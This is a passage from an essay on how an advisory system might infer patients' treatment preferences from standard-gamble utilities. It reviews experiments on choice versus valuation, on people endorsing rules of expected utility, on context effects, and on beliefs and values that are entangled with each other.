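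| Chance of a cure | Operation minus medication if *m* is 0.65 | Operation minus medication if *m* is 0.97 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.47 | Medication |
| 0.90 | +0.25 | −0.07 | Either |
| 0.98 | +0.33 | +0.01 | Operation |

At 0.50 and 0.98, every admissible value favours the same treatment, but the advice at 0.98 is fragile because it would not hold if the judges' real upper limit were 0.985. At 0.90, the right treatment depends on the patient.

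*Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes* proposes a similar procedure for real treatments. It assigns utilities to combinations of survival time and quality of life, and gives examples in which two utility functions favour different treatments for the same patient. A doctor can do the calculation with several utility functions and show the patient where the answers differ.

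An AI system that advised patients would still need some way to handle the case at 0.90. A designer might break the tie by picking the treatment with the better worst case across all the admissible values, but the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. On the scale used so far, the operation is worth 0.90 whatever *m* is, and the medication could be worth as little as 0.65, so the rule selects the operation. If we instead set death at 0 and life with the illness at 1, a cure is worth 1/*m*. The medication is then worth 1, and the operation is worth 0.90/*m*, which could be as little as 0.93, so the rule selects the medication, although nothing about the patient has changed. A rule that minimises the largest possible loss does a little better. It selects the operation on both scales, but the chance of success at which it switches treatments moves from 0.81 to about 0.78.

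It seems better to find out more about the patient. The system could ask whether she would accept the operation at some other chance of success. If she would accept it at 0.80, her *m* is at most 0.80, so she should also have it at 0.90. But if she would refuse it at 0.80, her *m* could still be above or below 0.90. Only a question about 0.90 is certain to tell the system whether she would accept at those odds, and that is the decision she already faces, so asking about odds is not very different from letting her choose. The system could more usefully ask what she thinks her chances are, what her days with the illness are like, and whether she wants her fear of surgery to count. If her answers show that she understands the choice, the system should defer to her, since the judges think either treatment is reasonable.

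Evidence about her past is most useful when she can't answer. If she is unconscious but last year refused a similar operation that she thought had a 93% chance of success, her *m* was probably at least 0.93 at the time. The medication is the better guess, provided she refused for good reasons and has not changed her mind.

### Predicting treatment choices

A range of values that yields few predictions has few chances to be wrong. If patients' chances of a cure were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the range from 0.65 to 0.97 would rule out one of the treatments for only 36% of them. A range from 0 to 1 would rule out nothing, so it would never be wrong. A fair test has to measure both how often the values yield a prediction and how often the prediction is right.

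The standard gamble, in which a patient names the odds at which she would be indifferent to a risky cure, gives a single number, *m*, which predicts a choice for almost everyone. The ideal study would obtain *m* from patients before a real decision, record what they believed their chances were (*p*), and see whether those with an *m* below *p* had the operation. Many medical studies use a looser comparison. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for patients with depression*, a randomised trial, compared patients' goals and concerns with the treatment they intended to choose. The two matched for only 38.2% of patients, excluding those who were unsure. The decision aid made no significant difference (37.1% matched with it and 39.1% without it).

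This apparently poor result for stated values depends on what counts as a match. The researchers split patients at the midpoints of two attitude scales, so a patient who had moderate doubts about a treatment but still thought it was worth having could count as choosing against her values.

The design of *Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* shows the same problem more clearly. If a man said that any possible side effect other than bowel problems had a lot of influence on him, the researchers counted only active surveillance (monitoring the cancer instead of treating it at once) as matching his preferences. But he could dread a side effect and still dread dying of cancer more. Suppose surgery would raise his chance of survival by 10 percentage points, with a 30% risk of a side effect that would reduce the value of his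 life by a fifth. He would gain about 0.10 of that value and lose about 0.06, so he should have the surgery. The study would count this as a mismatch because its definition does not include how much he values survival.

Standard gambles do include such weights, but the answers vary widely. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* reports the answers of 39 women about different kinds of breast reconstruction. The median value was above 0.90 for every kind of reconstruction and 0.86 for having none. But when the gamble included a risk of death, at least one woman valued having no reconstruction at 0.10. An adviser who used the median would tell such a woman to avoid an operation that she would accept despite a high risk of death. About half of the women gave implant-based reconstruction a value of 1, either because they were entirely content with that outcome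 or because they would not risk their lives at any odds.

The method of asking also affects *m*. In *Health Utility Bias*, Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin combine earlier studies to estimate the net effect of the biases in several methods, including the standard gamble. They note that economic analyses give each health state a single, presumably unique weight. But if the methods have different biases, a patient's *m* depends partly on which method the researcher uses.

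Imagining an outcome is also different from living with it. Patients undergoing radiotherapy have given different standard-gamble values to a written description of the treatment and to their own state of health, apparently because the description did not match their experience. A patient may therefore mispredict her own *m* even if she answers carefully and honestly.

Judges also have the difficulty of thinking about someone else. The closest real case is a relative acting as surrogate for an unconscious patient. In studies of hypothetical treatments, mostly life-sustaining ones, surrogates correctly predicted what patients said they wanted between 50% and 80% of the time, which in some studies was no better than chance. One likely reason is that a surrogate has to guess both what the patient would expect from the treatment and how she would value the results. Stipulating the patient's beliefs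 removes the first guess. But the judges are not trying to predict one person's values, so even perfect judges could not predict a patient's choices as well as a surrogate who knew her well.

### Choices and valuations of the same gamble

Economists have much more evidence on whether two measurements of the same preference agree. Suppose someone can have $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30. In a choice task, a researcher asks which she would take. In a valuation task, the researcher asks what certain sum she would consider as good as the gamble. If she says $12, her valuation implies that she would take the $14. A standard gamble is a valuation task whose answer is a probability instead of a sum of money. A patient who accepts or refuses an operation is making a choice, and the judges' verdicts are also about choices.

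Since the early 1970s, experimenters have repeatedly found that people choose the safer option more often than their valuations imply. Some psychologists have concluded that people construct their preferences differently for each question and have no stable ones. If this were true of *m*, the researcher would have no stable preferences to estimate.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) question this conclusion in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They point out that both measurements contain random error, and that there is no reason to expect the same amount in each. Suppose the gamble is really worth $13 to someone, so she slightly prefers the $14. If her errors in choosing have a standard deviation of $1, she will choose the $14 about 84% of the time. If her errors in valuing have a standard deviation of $4, her valuations will favour the $14 only about 60%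 of the time, even though her preference is the same.

In their model, a person with stable preferences should at least favour the same option more than half the time in both tasks. A group can fail this condition even when every member meets it. Suppose half of a group choose the safe option 95% of the time and value it more highly 55% of the time, while the other half choose it 45% of the time and value it more highly 5% of the time. The group as a whole then chooses the safe option 70% of the time but values it more highly only 30% of the time.

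O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 experiments from two recent papers in which the same people had made choices and given valuations. In roughly 70% to 80% of the experiments, more people chose the safer option than valued it more highly. But even under the strictest assumptions about error and differences between people, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones differed from the model's predictions by a statistically significant amount.

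This test is weak because stable preferences are compatible with so many results. The recent experiments allowed a stronger test because they linked each person's choices to her own valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted these data into 84 groups, assumed that preferences and errors followed normal distributions, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and when valuing in the other half. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection can mean either that preferences are unstable or that the assumptions about error are wrong.

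The direction did depend on the type of gamble. People tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations when the options were a certain sum and a gamble with two possible outcomes, and less cautious when the gamble had three. Our patient's decision is of the first type because the medication is certain to work and the operation will either cure or kill her. If the pattern for money also holds for treatments, patients will refuse more operations than we would predict from their standard-gamble answers. A researcher could check this by asking each patient both kinds of question, which would also show how noisy her answers were.

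### Accepting the reasoning behind the advice

An adviser who tells a patient that her values favour the operation asks her to accept a way of reasoning from values to choices. Savage accepted it when he changed his mind about Allais's lotteries. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would too. They gave 29 people hypothetical versions of Allais's choices, showed them an argument against the way they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate Savage's axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that more recent experiments, which met modern standards, had similar results.

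In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) came to a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first showed 110 participants, mostly students, six rules implied by expected utility theory. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Participants then chose between lotteries that tempted them to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had wanted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Each participant was paid according to one of their decisions, picked at random.

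| Rule | Wanted the rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which you prefer | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
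| Changing a part that two lotteries share should not change which you prefer | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Make the same choice each time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

The last three columns show what participants did about each conflict, leaving out a few who changed their choices but remained inconsistent. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changes that fit the rule as corrections of mistakes. They also offered the opposite of each rule, to see whether participants would accept any rule from an experimenter, and only about 10% of participants wanted these opposite rules.

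The evidence is weaker for the fourth rule, independence, which is central to expected utility. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants who had broken independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts. Participants who had asked for the *opposite* of independence and then broken that opposite rule changed their choices to fit it just as often. People who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices, while those with lower scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule. We would expect the reverse if careful thought led people to accept independence.

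Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and tested the first rule again in a replication with 451 people. They confirm that people want to follow the rules, but the evidence that people see violations as mistakes is good only for the first and third rules in the table. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to notice when they have broken them, even after an explanation.

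Herweg and colleagues argue that the original design made the rules look too attractive. A sensible rule is more appealing beside its silly opposite, and the lotteries gave participants no reason to break it on purpose. Their version dropped the opposites and showed what both lotteries would pay on each draw, as in this example:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
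| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38% chance. The second rule in the table therefore favours the first lottery. But anyone choosing the first lottery would have a 20% chance of winning nothing when the second would have paid €30, and a person may choose the second to avoid regretting that outcome.

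Among the 237 participants in the main analysis, support for the rules was much lower, ranging from 83% for the rule about larger prizes to 40% for the rule about shared parts. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up wanting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the rule and breaking it. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The 70% figure probably overstates how many people had good reasons for breaking a rule, because it would also include anyone who ignored a rule from the start and never revised anything.

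Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a third design in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and presented the same gambles in different ways, for instance once as a series of stages and once as a single list of final odds. When a student answered inconsistently, they showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. About half of the time, they instead showed students consistent answers, to see whether merely being asked would make people change their minds. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs of answers but only 1.9% of consistent ones.

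By the end of the second session, the rate of inconsistency across presentations had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the rate of circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of random error fell by 70%, while average caution did not clearly change. Reconsideration could therefore make estimates of a patient's *m* more precise without systematically shifting them. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the revised choices are closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning, which makes the procedure a small, testable version of idealisation.

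The students did not give up every inconsistency. They still let their choices depend on what else could have happened, which expected utility treats as irrelevant. This fits Herweg and colleagues' finding that people may break rules on purpose when they might feel regret. Regret could make winning nothing a different outcome, so the researcher faces Broome's question again.

Payment does not explain why these experiments disagree. Nielsen and Rehbeck paid participants according to their decisions, as did Herweg and colleagues, but the two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. Benjamin and colleagues used hypothetical choices, and their results are closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's. This is mildly reassuring for a method that has to use imaginary patients, although none of these comparisons varies payment alone.

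Advising the patient also requires fewer rules than expected utility does. Suppose the judges think that she could not rationally have the operation at a 0.60 chance of success. To conclude that she should take the medication when the operation's chance is 0.50, an adviser only needs to assume that a higher chance of a cure is better than a lower one and that her preferences are not circular. Most people want to follow both rules. They often broke the first in the lottery experiments, but it would be hard to miss when comparing the same operation at two success rates. An adviser needs independence to evaluate an option like the milder operation, which could leave the patient cured, still ill or dead. Valuing it at 0.425 + 0.5*m* assumes that she averages utilities, and the evidence that people endorse this is much weaker.

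Researchers could test endorsement directly by giving patients the advice itself. They could also borrow Nielsen and Rehbeck's control by giving volunteers an imaginary decision and showing them either the real advice or its opposite, with equally confident explanations. If 80% accepted the real advice and 75% accepted its opposite, most of them would be trusting the adviser rather than assessing the reasons.

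### Why real choices are harder

The described patient knows that her chance of a cure is exactly 0.90, but a real patient may believe only that she will "probably be fine". If she means something between 0.95 and 0.99, and refuses, nobody can tell whether her refusal falls outside the range in which the judges accept both treatments. Her surgeon may not know the true figure either. If 18 of his last 20 patients recovered, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 68% to 99%, which covers nearly all of that range.

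A better questionnaire can help with part of this problem by having the patient give a number, showing her what 90 recoveries out of 100 look like, and checking that her answers are consistent. But it can't give her a precise belief if she doesn't have one, and the surgeon could learn his true success rate only by performing more operations.

Real outcomes also involve more than any description includes. *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios* describes a study at paediatric clinics in Indianapolis that randomly gave parents standard gambles about either "a serious illness" or "cancer", in otherwise identical text. Parents of healthy children assigned a lower quality of life to the scenarios labelled as cancer. The label may have changed their beliefs by leading them to expect more pain or a relapse. It may also have affected their values, if they found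 the thought of a child having cancer worse in itself. Stating how likely pain and relapse are could separate these explanations. It would not remove the effect on values, and perhaps it should not, because a real family also has to live with knowing that the illness is cancer.

A third difficulty is that people's choices can depend on which other options are available. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. Suppose 70% of people prefer Paris. Adding a trip to London without the coffee might raise the share who choose London with coffee from 30% to 40%, even though nobody has a reason to take the new option.

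The work builds on a theory in which people have stable preferences but are unsure how much each option is worth to them. They roughly estimate each option's value and also compare the options feature by feature. For example, when the options include London with and without coffee, London with coffee is clearly the better of the two, and people take this as a sign that it is a good option overall. A standard model of noisily rational choice would wrongly count the extra votes for London as evidence of how much people like it.

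De Peuter and colleagues tested their models on people's choices of hotels, cars, voting districts and rental properties. Their best version reduced a measure of prediction error by about 6% for hotels and 4% for properties compared with the standard model. For cars, an existing model that learns the effects of other options from the data did better than either of theirs. Allowing for context improves predictions somewhat, but no single theory of context is best for every kind of choice.

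The same effect could influence judges. Suppose they are considering a choice between the medication and a new operation with a 90% chance of success. If the researcher adds an older operation with an 85% chance, the new one may look better by comparison. Judges might then become less willing to let the patient refuse it, although the older operation gives her no new reason to have surgery. Researchers can largely remove this problem in a questionnaire by presenting two treatments at a time, or by varying the third option and measuring how much the answers change. But a real patient will see whatever options her hospital offers, so a researcher who wants to predict her choice has to model how those options influence her.

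The hardest problem for the method is that a real patient may not have separate beliefs, values and a decision rule. *Human decision processes are not well factored* proposes that beliefs, values and ways of deciding are entangled, so that a change in one can change the others. One of its examples is people who reject evidence because it threatens their political values. This is usually explained by saying that they have separate beliefs and values, and that a bias interferes with how they update their beliefs. The author objects that psychologists have found a great many biases, and that we should be suspicious of a model that needs a new correction for each one. In a personal example, a colleague criticised the author's idea for a new tool, and the author's belief that the tool would be useful was mixed up with liking the idea because it was the author's own.

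The patient may be in the same position. Suppose she hates hospitals, thinks the operation has a 70% chance of success, and says that her *m* is 0.75, so she refuses the operation. Her doctor then convinces her that the real figure is 95%. If her *m* stays at 0.75, she should now have the operation. But she refuses again, and now says that life with the illness is perhaps only a little worse than full health. Learning her values first and correcting her beliefs afterwards fails because the correction changed how she values life with the illness.

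Defenders of the usual model can reply that her *m* was always about 0.96, and that she never needed to think hard about it while she expected the operation to go badly. They could also say that she had one fixed aim, to avoid the hospital, and invented reasons to suit it. Both replies keep beliefs and values separate. One commenter on the essay suggests that the two can still be distinct but depend on each other in more complicated ways. Another thinks that resistance to evidence often comes from mistrust, since we learn most facts about distant things from other people and it is risky to accept them from opponents. On this view, a patient who ignored a surgeon's figures because she thought he wanted her money would be reasoning sensibly from her beliefs about him.

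A third commenter argues that no limited mind could keep beliefs and values completely separate, because updating every possible model of the world on each piece of evidence would take far too much computation. The distinction can still be useful. According to the essay itself, people can work out consistent beliefs and values for a particular problem, though this takes effort and the results may clash with their other motives. A patient making one important decision may well be able to do this.

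A questionnaire can detect entanglement by asking for the patient's *m* before and after she learns the true success rate. If her *m* rises whenever her chances improve, and always by enough to justify refusing, the researcher should not treat it as a fixed value to combine with other odds. A questionnaire can't remove entanglement the way it can remove a misleading third option. It might help her separate what she expects from what she wants, but she would then be forming an *m* as she answered, and different questions might have led her to a different *m*.
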